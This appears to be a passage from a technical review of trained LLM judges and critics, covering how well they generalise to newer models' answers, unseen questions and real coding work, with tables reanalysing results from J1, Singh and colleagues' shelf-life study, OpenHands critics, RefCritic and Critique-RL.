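Since 2025, developers have tried to make trained judges more general through reinforcement learning, more varied data or both. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 22,000 answer pairs, 17,000 from chat and 5,000 from mathematics. The judge reasons before choosing the better answer, and part of its reward depends on choosing correctly in both answer orders. The tests also included the Llama models without this training, so readers can see what it changed in each subject.

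| Questions | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in the training data) | 62.9% | 70.0% | 73.1% | 86.0% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 56.3% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 79.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 51.4% | 53.2% | 61.2% | 65.9% |
| Python programming | 50.1% | 53.1% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 52.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% |

Training improved accuracy in every row, but guessing would give 50%, so the smaller judge was still of little use on science, programming and precise instructions. The larger judge gained at least 4.7 points in each of these areas. EvalPlanner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained on the same pairs with DPO, scored below the untrained model in four of the five rows. This suggests the training method matters as well as the data.

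But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested RM-R1, another judge trained this way, on judging whether a model had used software tools correctly. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so guessing would give 25%. RM-R1 scored 19.9% with 14 billion parameters and 23.9% with 32 billion. Qwen3-8B, a general model, scored 64.8%.

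The FARE judges used supervised fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples covering five tasks, including comparing answers, finding wrong steps and rating single answers. FARE generated the training judgements itself, and the developers kept only those that reached the correct verdict. The 20-billion-parameter version improved on its base model in all five pairwise tests, by 0.6 to 15.3 points. The largest gain was on tool use, but the training data included tool-use examples, so this doesn't show transfer to a new domain. GPT-5 scored higher than either FARE model on the other four tests.

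Qian, Zhang and colleagues found in *JudgePanel* (August 2026) that specialised judges still didn't consistently beat general models. Skywork-Critic-70B, a fine-tuned judge, beat the general model Llama-3.3-70B by 6.0 points on RewardBench. It led by 2.8 points on the harder JudgeBench and by 1.0 on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge.

Qian and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on chat comparisons, first to imitate discussions between several stronger models and then with reinforcement learning. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, compared with 67.1% for the best of the other models they tested, a general reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. Their main comparison leaves out the model before this training, so it isn't clear how much of the lead came from the training.

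They then adapted the judge to each benchmark with 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets. This raised its JudgeBench score to 77.9% and its scores on three other benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The adaptation needs far less data than training a new judge, but the user has to know in advance what kind of material the judge will evaluate and collect correct labels for it.

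## Judges tested on newer models and unseen questions

A judge can go out of date even if its task and scoring format stay the same, because users keep giving it new questions and answers from newer models. In September 2025, Singh and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research and two American universities measured how much accuracy judges lose this way. Huang and colleagues had described fine-tuned judges as classifiers for one task. Singh and colleagues tested judges on a single task, choosing the better of two answers, and varied only the questions and answers.

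### Changing the questions and the answers separately

Singh and colleagues write a judge's input as X = Q × R × R, where Q is the distribution of questions and R the distribution of answers. Q changes when, for example, a mathematics competition sets new problems, and R changes when someone releases a new model, which may be right more often and may also write differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models tend to write longer answers.

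Researchers had already made the same separation for reward models. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested new questions by moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and tested new answers by keeping the questions and having Llama 3 8B answer them. According to the survey, reward models derived from DPO-trained models lost up to 7% in accuracy on another model's answers.

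### Pairs written by a single model

Singh and colleagues took their questions from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Each answering model tried each question 20 times, and the team marked the attempts against the known answers.

On DeepScaleR, the models fell into two groups. The weak ones, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, the weak group was right 34% to 43% of the time and the strong group 56% to 69%. The strong models were also generally newer, so the weak group can stand in for last year's models and the strong group for this year's.

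Every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model to the same question. One choice is therefore objectively right, and the judge can't find it by recognising the style of a model that is usually right.

This design leaves out any question that a model always or never got right, which removes hard questions from the weak models' set and easy ones from the strong models' set. The team then kept only the questions that appear in both sets, so a difference between a judge's scores on the two sets can't come from one having harder questions.

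The study trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B as judges, with GPT-4o as the teacher. It trained each base model in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and a combination of the two. For each model and method, it trained one judge on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models' answers. This produced nine matched pairs of judges on DeepScaleR and six on MMLU-Pro, where the study used only Ministral and Mistral. No judge was given answers written by its own base model.

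A verdict counted only if it was right in both orders of the answers, so guessing would score 25%.

### One judge through all the measures

The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-Small-24B on DeepScaleR before training and after DPO. "Seen" questions appeared in the judge's training data, but the answers in the test were always new.

| Judge | Weak answers, seen questions | Strong answers, seen questions | Weak answers, unseen questions | Strong answers, unseen questions |
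|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.00% | 37.69% | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Trained on weak answers | 76.57% | 72.16% | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| Trained on strong answers | 73.75% | 79.12% | 66.30% | 69.73% |

In the formulas below, J is the judge, and its subscript shows which answers it was trained on. The subscript of Acc shows the kind of answer in the test. All rows except the last two use unseen questions.

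| What it measures | Formula | This judge |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on newer models' answers | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 |
| Gain from retraining | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37 |
| Backward compatibility | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 |
| Retrained judge's shortfall on older answers | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) | 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43 |
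| Loss on unseen questions, weak answers | Acc_unseen(J_weak) − Acc_seen(J_weak) | 68.56 − 76.57 = −8.01 |
| Loss on unseen questions, strong answers | Acc_unseen(J_strong) − Acc_seen(J_strong) | 69.73 − 79.12 = −9.39 |

A judge trained on weaker models' answers loses about 3 points of accuracy when it grades newer, stronger models. Retraining it on the new models' answers more than recovers the loss, but lowers its accuracy on the old models' answers by about 2 points. Accuracy falls more on new questions than on new models' answers.

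### Results for the other judges

The nine pairs of judges trained on DeepScaleR mostly follow the same pattern.

| Base model and recipe | Loss on newer answers | Gain from retraining | Backward compatibility | Unseen questions, weak answers | Unseen questions, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
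| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 | −10.2 |

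Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, and retraining always helped. Each test has 2,500 pairs, so the difference between two tests has a margin of error of roughly ±2.6 points. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why scores fell in all nine cases and rose each time after retraining, even though the judges shared much of their test material.

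Singh and colleagues' raw accuracies show almost the same gain from retraining with DPO for Mistral-24B (4.4 points) as for Ministral-8B (4.3 points). This doesn't support their claim that retraining with DPO helps larger models more. They give Mistral-24B's gain as 7.6 points, but that is Ministral-8B's gain with the combined recipe.

On MMLU-Pro, the losses on newer answers were smaller, between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that a change of answering model affects judges of knowledge questions less than judges of long mathematical reasoning. The gap between the weak and strong models was about the same size on both sets, which fits this explanation, but each MMLU-Pro loss is individually within the margin of error.

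Seventeen of the 18 DeepScaleR judges and all 12 MMLU-Pro judges did worse on unseen questions. These questions weren't much harder in themselves, since no untrained model lost more than 1.7 points on them. On average, most of the trained judges' drop must therefore come from no longer having the advantage that training gives on the questions it covers.

The judges may have learned the answers to those questions in training. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39% of the verifiers' false alarms involved a mistake in their own solution. A judge that remembers the right answer can avoid such mistakes.

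SFT judges usually lost the least accuracy on unseen questions, but their accuracy was also lower to begin with. On strong models' answers to unseen questions, strong-trained Mistral reached 47.7% with SFT and 69.7% with DPO. Training raised the DPO judge's accuracy by 41 points on seen questions and 32 on unseen ones, so it kept about three quarters of its improvement. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges "do not fully generalize", which is fair, but most of the improvement does generalise.

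The loss matters less for a grader with a fixed set of questions, such as the AdvancedMathBench verifier.

### Updating an old judge

Training a new judge whenever a strong model appears takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They trained each weak-trained DPO judge on strong models' answers for one more pass through the data, which took about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from scratch. The table shows accuracy on unseen DeepScaleR questions.

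| Base model | Answers in the test | Old judge | Updated judge | Trained from scratch on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

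Singh and colleagues describe continual training as a more balanced way to adapt, because the gap between a judge's accuracy on weak and strong answers shrank for all three models. However, Mistral's gap shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8 mostly because its accuracy on weak answers, which had been higher, fell after the update. Ministral's shrank entirely for that reason. Only Llama clearly improved on strong answers.

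The paper also states that the advantage of training from scratch "largely disappears" for Ministral and Mistral, but in the raw accuracies this advantage is still about 4 points for all three base models. The updated judge's improvement over the old one is close to zero for Ministral and Mistral, so the paper seems to have compared the wrong pair of judges.

The updates did help on seen questions, raising accuracy on strong models' answers by 3.3 points for Mistral and 3.0 for Ministral. The extra pass used the same questions as the original training, so the judges may mainly have learned more about those questions.

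These results come from a cautious setting of DPO, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. With a looser setting, Llama did even better on strong answers, but Ministral and Mistral did worse than the old judges on both kinds of answer. Results from three models and two settings are only weak evidence against updating, but they give little reason to prefer it to retraining.

A later system, *J-Zero* (2026), had more success. It repeatedly updates a judge alongside the model it grades. On RM-Bench, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard pairs, stayed the same on normal ones and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on easy ones. According to the paper, this happens because a strong model rarely writes an obviously bad answer, so the judge gets more practice with close comparisons as training goes on. RM-Bench is a fixed test, though, so these figures don't measure how well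 the judge keeps up as the model it grades changes.

### Harder comparisons or unfamiliar ones?

A judge trained on weak models' answers might do worse on strong models' answers because they are unfamiliar, or because their mistakes are harder for anyone to find. Retraining would fix only the first problem.

Eight of the nine strong-trained judges did better on strong answers than on weak ones, which would be unexpected if strong answers were simply harder to judge. On average, weak-trained judges scored 3.6 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, while strong-trained judges scored 1.6 points higher. If unfamiliar answers lower both groups' scores by the same amount, unfamiliarity accounts for 2.6 points of the 3.6-point loss and harder comparisons for the other 1.0, since 2.6 + 1.0 = 3.6 and 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6. The average gain from retraining, 4.1 points, also exceeds the average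 loss of 3.6.

The untrained models also lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points on strong answers, even though they had no judge training on weak answers and so strong answers shouldn't have been any less familiar to them. Their average loss of 3.5 points is almost the same as that of the weak-trained judges. It seems that strong models' answers are harder to judge unless the judge has trained on strong answers, and that training on weak answers doesn't help with this extra difficulty. However, the untrained models scored only 28% to 41%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a few points may not mean the same thing for them as for a trained judge.

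Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. They had 15 general models answer questions and check one another's answers, one at a time. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, which made the wrong solution look well organised.

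Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern in competition proofs. All three of the leading models they tested as checkers found mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, easiest to catch and those by Gemini 2.5 Pro hardest. None of the checkers in these studies was trained specifically as a critic, so the studies can't show how much retraining would help.

A judge doesn't always become unreliable when it grades a new model's answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's probabilities using answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and then froze the judge. It served as the reward model for a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers changed as it trained. Over 25,600 answers per run, the judge's probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, half the difference for a more usual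 judge built on the same underlying model. The adjusted judge's average reward never exceeded Qwen's true accuracy.

This result is encouraging for reward models, but the test differs somewhat from the one Singh and colleagues ran. Qwen3-1.7B is a small model and not clearly stronger than the other four. A judge can also give sensible probabilities on average and still pick the wrong answer when the two are close.

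### How far the results apply

No one appears to have repeated the shelf-life experiment directly. The judges have 8 to 24 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025, as do most of the models whose answers they judged. Today's models are much stronger, and the experiment doesn't show whether the loss keeps growing as the gap widens. It also didn't include judges trained by reinforcement learning, which kept more of their ability in an unfamiliar format when Wu and colleagues tested them on judging images.

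All the questions have a short answer that a program can check. An attempt with faulty reasoning and the right final answer therefore counts as correct, and the judge is instructed to prefer such an attempt if both are flawed. A judge can do well here by solving the problem and checking each attempt's final answer. That wouldn't work for a proof, an essay or a code review, and changing the answering model might affect results on those tasks more or less than on mathematics problems.

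The study also can't separate the effect of newer models from that of stronger ones, because the two groups of models differ in both age and strength. It therefore doesn't show how much trouble a judge would have with a new small model that writes in an unfamiliar style but makes familiar mistakes.

### Ranking new models with an old judge

A judge that worked well on last year's models may rank this year's in the wrong order if it misses more of one model's mistakes than another's. A loss of accuracy that affects every model equally wouldn't cause this.

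In a hypothetical case, two new models each answer 1,000 questions, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. Model A makes mistakes of the kind the judge was tested on, and the judge rejects 68% of them. Model B makes subtler mistakes, and the judge rejects 17%. Zhou and colleagues measured the 68% and 17% rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score from the judge |
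|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 570 | 128 | 69.8% |
| B | 550 | 522 | 374 | 89.6% |

The judge puts Model B ahead by 20 points when it is actually worse by 5. Lee and colleagues' correction formula could correct the scores, but only with new human labels for each model.

Judges can also accept correct work from some models more often than from others. In a study by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. That difference of nearly 8 points is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

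The shelf-life study gives a reason to retest a judge whenever the models change, although it doesn't measure ranking errors, because both answers in each pair come from the same model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes researchers retesting a judge on five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They selected 105 responses before the judge's verdicts were available, then compared the verdicts with their own labels. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which replaced one of the five models, they had to check another 21 responses.

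The judge agreed with the researchers on whether a response gave a faithful description in 102 of 105 cases (97%). But it called every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones, and its balanced F1 on this question was zero. Three responses are too few to estimate how often the judge rejects flawed responses, and a random sample will contain fewer flawed ones as models improve. A useful recheck has to seek out flawed answers by the new models, even though these take the longest to find.

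Replacing the judge can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. This can happen even when backward compatibility is good, because two judges that are each wrong about a third of the pairs can be wrong about different pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends giving the new judge a fixed set of familiar items to score before using it for anything important. If all the scores have moved up or down together, a simple adjustment is enough. If the items' order has changed, no conversion formula can restore the old order, and the new judge has to score everything again. If the new judge can no longer tell the items apart, the paper advises against using it.

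## Critics trained on task outcomes and tested on new tasks

The judges that Singh and colleagues tested learned from questions with known answers. Most real work has no known answer to check against, so some developers train critics on outcomes, such as whether a team kept the code an agent wrote, or whether a second model got the right answer after reading the critique. Outcomes are often cheaper to collect than expert labels, but they don't directly measure whether the faults a critic reports are real.

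### Learning from what happened to the code

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, April 2025) describes a critic for OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The critic was trained on whether agents' attempts passed unit tests. Using it to choose among five attempts raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests, from 60.6% to 66.4%. Wang hoped that a critic trained on enough data would generalise to everyday programming.

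In March 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, put that hope to the test. Their critic, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, reads the log of one segment of work, which runs from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it has finished. It predicts whether the segment succeeded. The team had 151,837 segments from real use and trained critics on three signals:

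- **Merged changes.** Every segment that contributed to a pull request counts as a success if the project accepted the pull request. The label is the same even if a later segment replaced the earlier work.
- **Surviving code.** This is the share of the lines a segment added or changed that remain in the final merged version.
- **Rubric features.** OpenAI's model o3 read each log and marked 24 features, including 13 problems with the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests, and 9 aspects of the user's reaction, such as asking the agent to undo its work. It didn't see the outcome.

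Only 6% of the segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival label, but every segment had rubric marks. The critic learned to predict the marks as well as the outcome, so it could also learn from segments that had neither label.

Neither outcome is the same as correctness, because a team may merge a bug or delete sound code when its plans change. The most successful version of the critic also counted a segment as a success only if all of its code survived, so a segment that kept 80 of its 100 lines became an example of failure.

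The rubric marks predicted failure much better on benchmarks than in real use. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when o3 had marked a feature. SWE-Gym is a training benchmark similar to SWE-bench.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | −25 | −16 | −5 |
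| Added things nobody requested | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| User asked to undo the work | – | – | −13 |

Unfinished work is much more likely than other work to fail a benchmark's tests, but a user may keep the code and ask the agent to finish it. A critic that learned from benchmarks to penalise unfinished work would therefore be wrong about many real segments.

### From benchmarks to real projects

Wang and colleagues measured the critics with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The middle column of the table shows the AUC on real segments held out of training. The last column shows how often the attempt that the critic scored highest out of eight was correct, on the 148 SWE-bench tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

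| Training signal | AUC in real use | Best of eight on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubrics, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Survival and rubrics, half or more counts as success | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival and rubrics, only full survival counts | 0.69 | 73.8% |
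| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a critic trained on benchmarks was useless on real projects, because real sessions lack the clear test results of a benchmark and users' goals change along the way.

Training on real use helped, but not every time. The paper's text gives a range of 0.64 to 0.69 for the critics trained on real use, but its table includes three lower values, the lowest being 0.51. Adding the rubrics raised the AUC in one version and lowered it in the other three.

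Even 0.69 is modest. The best critic had a precision of 60% and a recall of 87%. Since about 54% of the test segments counted as successes, these figures imply that it rejected only about a third of the failed ones.

The critics also differed in how much training data they had, as well as where it came from. The benchmark-trained critic had 4,238 attempts, and the others had those plus about 150,000 real segments. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained similar critics on up to 100,000 benchmark attempts. With fewer than 5,000, choosing from more attempts could make the results worse, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones. With more than 20,000, the results generally improved. The benchmark-trained critic may therefore have done poorly on SWE-bench partly because it had too little data. Shum and colleagues didn't test their critics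 on real projects, where a much larger benchmark set might also help.

The critic reproduced o3's rubric marks fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.78, but this doesn't measure whether the marks were right. In the test data, o3 marked 40% of segments as failing to follow an instruction, yet in the larger analysis, segments with this mark succeeded almost as often as the rest. Some of these marks may be nitpicks or hallucinated faults that the critic has learned to repeat.

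### Choosing among several attempts

The best critic raised the success rate from 57.9% to 73.8% on the 148 tasks where the choice mattered. Across all 500 tasks, the rate rose from 73.2% to 77.8%. A perfect critic would have scored 100% on the 148 tasks, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

A critic can be good at choosing among attempts at the same task and still predict real outcomes poorly. One version picked a correct attempt 72.1% of the time but had an AUC of only 0.54 in real use, because that AUC depends on comparing segments from different users and projects. Shum and colleagues found a similar mismatch between two of their critics. Using them to choose attempts improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095. When the team used each as a reward model, one supported steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse.

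The SWE-bench attempts came from agents running on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When choosing among four attempts by the same agent, the critic trained on survival alone did 7.0 points better than random choice for Sonnet but 8.1 points worse for Opus. The best rubric-trained critic beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Wang and colleagues conclude that rubrics keep the gains positive for both agents, although another of their rubric-trained critics did 1.2 points worse than random choice for Opus.

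These gains are much smaller than the 14.8 points the best critic gained when choosing from four attempts drawn from both agents. On some tasks, one agent may usually succeed where the other fails, so part of the larger gain probably comes from identifying which agent is more likely to be right. A user with only one agent can expect gains closer to the smaller figures.

Wang and colleagues also tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5, and report a gain of 17.7 points with an average of 1.35 attempts. The gain is hard to interpret because the benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points on the same measure, even though the attempt it scored highest out of eight was right 12.3 points less often than a random one.

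OpenHands now offers the critic to its users. The OpenHands documentation labels the feature "highly experimental".

### Rewarding a critique for the correction it leads to

A critic that writes advice can be rewarded based on the result of that advice. Another model uses the critique to revise its answer, and a program checks the revised answer against the known correct one, so no one has to label the critique.

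An invented fault should earn less on average under this reward. Suppose an answer works out the change from £20 after buying three £4 notebooks and a £5 pen: 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17, 20 − 17 = 13. If the critic points out the faulty subtraction, the answering model can correct the result to £3. If the critic instead claims that 3 × 4 is 14, a model that uses that figure gets £1, and a model that ignores the critique may repeat £13. Both answers are wrong, so the critic earns nothing. But a capable model may redo the whole calculation and reach £3 despite the critique, in which case the critic is still rewarded.

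Some evidence suggests that bad critiques lead to worse revisions. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), every answering model improved when given critiques from one judge, but critiques from a weaker judge often lowered their scores.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, combined this reward with one for the verdict. For each critique of a mathematics answer, the answering model writes eight revisions, and the critic's reward is

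reward = verdict + λ × share of correct revisions

The verdict term is 1 if the critic is right about whether the answer is correct. The second term counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. The table uses λ = 1 and made-up numbers of correct revisions.

| Original answer | Critic's response | Correct revisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Flawed, with the real fault | 6 of 8 | 1.75 |
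| Wrong | Flawed, with an invented fault | 2 of 8 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | Sound | Not counted | 0 |
| Right | Sound | Not counted | 1 |
| Right | Flawed | Not counted | 0 |

The critic loses half a point for the invented fault but still earns far more than it would by accepting the answer. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which grades the reported faults directly, would have reduced the reward to zero. The formula also slightly favours strictness. If half of the revisions made after a flag succeed, flagging has the higher expected reward whenever the answer is more than 40% likely to be wrong.

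Tang and colleagues first trained critics by supervised fine-tuning alone. For Qwen2.5-14B on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, this raised verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The 80.6% may be less impressive than it looks, because Qwen solved only 14.4% of the problems, so a critic that rejected every answer in a typical sample would be right about 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues also found that many critiques reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning or gave advice too vague to act on.

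They then used reinforcement learning, first with λ = 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then with λ = 1. The table shows the share of AIME 2025 answers that were correct after one round of critique and revision.

| Critic | Qwen2.5-14B answering | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 49.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 51.3% |
| Reward for the verdict | 18.5% | 55.1% |
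| Reward for the revision as well | 21.2% | 56.3% |

Some of the last step's gain comes from extra training. The Qwen critic reached 19.6% when trained for just as long on verdicts alone, so the revision reward itself added 1.6 points. Better verdicts also help revision, because the answering model rewrites only the answers that the critic rejects.

RefCritic also became better at locating errors, although it was trained without labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the Qwen version's average score rose from 49.7 before training to 68.0 after. This suggests that the critic was learning to find real faults as well as to prompt a second try.

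The critic was trained only on mathematics, but it also helped somewhat with programming and science questions. Compared with the same models acting as critics without that training, it raised the share of correct answers by 2.0 and 1.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 0.5 and 1.6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gains on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, were 6.7 and 6.3 points.

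### Critique-RL's two stages

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried several ways of rewarding the critic only for the revised answer, and found that its verdicts suffered. When the critic earned 1 point for any correct final answer, it became too cautious, protecting correct answers but doing little to fix wrong ones. When it earned 1 point for a repaired answer and only 0.2 for one that was right and stayed right, it became too aggressive and led the answering model to change correct answers to wrong ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers and made them worse on the other.

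Their solution was to train the verdict first:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the answering model to solve problems and to revise its answers in response to a critique. The answering model doesn't change after this.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 critiques gives the critic a starting point. A small general model wrote the critiques, and the team kept those that led to a correct revision.
3. In stage I, the critic judges answers by the answering model. It earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, and nobody revises anything.
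4. In stage II, the answering model revises its answer after each critique. The critic now earns 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus a smaller bonus if the verdict was correct. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the stage I critic.

The paper gives the size of the bonus as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix.

| Verdict | Revised answer | Reward with a 0.2 bonus | Reward with a 0.9 bonus |
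|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With either bonus, a wrong verdict followed by a correct answer earns a higher reward than a right verdict followed by a wrong answer, so Stage II still gives the revision more weight than the verdict.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 36.9% without a critic.

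| Critic | Correct after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Both stages, no verdict bonus or penalty in stage II | 47.3% | 77.7% |

Both stages helped, but most of the improvement in verdicts came from rewarding them at all, whether in stage I or stage II.

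Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o check 600 critiques that had led to a correction. It rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality and 96.2% of their verdicts as correct. In the other 3.8%, about 23 cases, the critic had apparently judged a wrong answer to be correct, and the answering model had corrected it anyway. The sample excludes critiques that failed to help or led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, so these figures don't measure how often the critic's reports are true in general.

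### The transfer result on TheoremQA

Xi and colleagues claim that the critic generalises to unfamiliar tasks. One of their tests used TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. A critic based on Qwen2.5-7B advised a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table compares the results with those on MATH-500, which is similar to the critic's training data. The last two rows show what a critic would score by giving the same verdict every time.

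| Critic | MATH-500 answers correct | MATH-500 verdicts correct | TheoremQA answers correct | TheoremQA verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.60% | – | 21.63% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.60% | 83.40% | 29.75% | 24.38% |
| Critique-RL | 86.60% | 93.00% | 30.38% | 51.13% |
| Accepts every answer | – | 84.60% | – | 21.63% |
| Rejects every answer | – | 15.40% | – | 78.37% |

Answer accuracy rose from 21.63% to 30.38%, but the fine-tuned critic had already raised it to 29.75%. Critique-RL's reinforcement learning added the remaining 0.63 percentage points, or five more correct answers out of 800 questions.

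The fine-tuned critic can't have identified many of the errors. It was right only 24.38% of the time, so it must have accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers, or about 96% if it accepted nearly all the correct ones. The answering model still got 65 more questions right after reading its critiques, but most of that gain probably came from having a second attempt.

Results with a second answering model, Qwen2.5-72B, support this explanation. It started at almost the same level, 21.38%, and the fine-tuned critic's verdicts were about as accurate (23.00%), but Qwen's answers improved by only 0.25 points. With Critique-RL they reached 23.50%. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.9 points, more than with the reasoning model, although the overall gain was much smaller.

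Part of the drop in verdict accuracy from 93.00% to 51.13% may come from the share of wrong answers, which was 15% in the MATH-500 set and 78% in the TheoremQA set. If the critic accepted 97% of correct answers on both sets, it rejected 71% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and 38% on TheoremQA. Had it also rejected 71% of wrong answers on TheoremQA, its verdicts there would have been 77% accurate. Under the 97% assumption, the larger share of wrong answers explains about 16 points of the drop, and a loss of ability to detect errors explains the other 26.

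On unfamiliar material, Critique-RL's verdicts were still more than twice as accurate as the fine-tuned critic's. But their accuracy was only 51.13%, so they would have been a poor way to decide which answers to trust.

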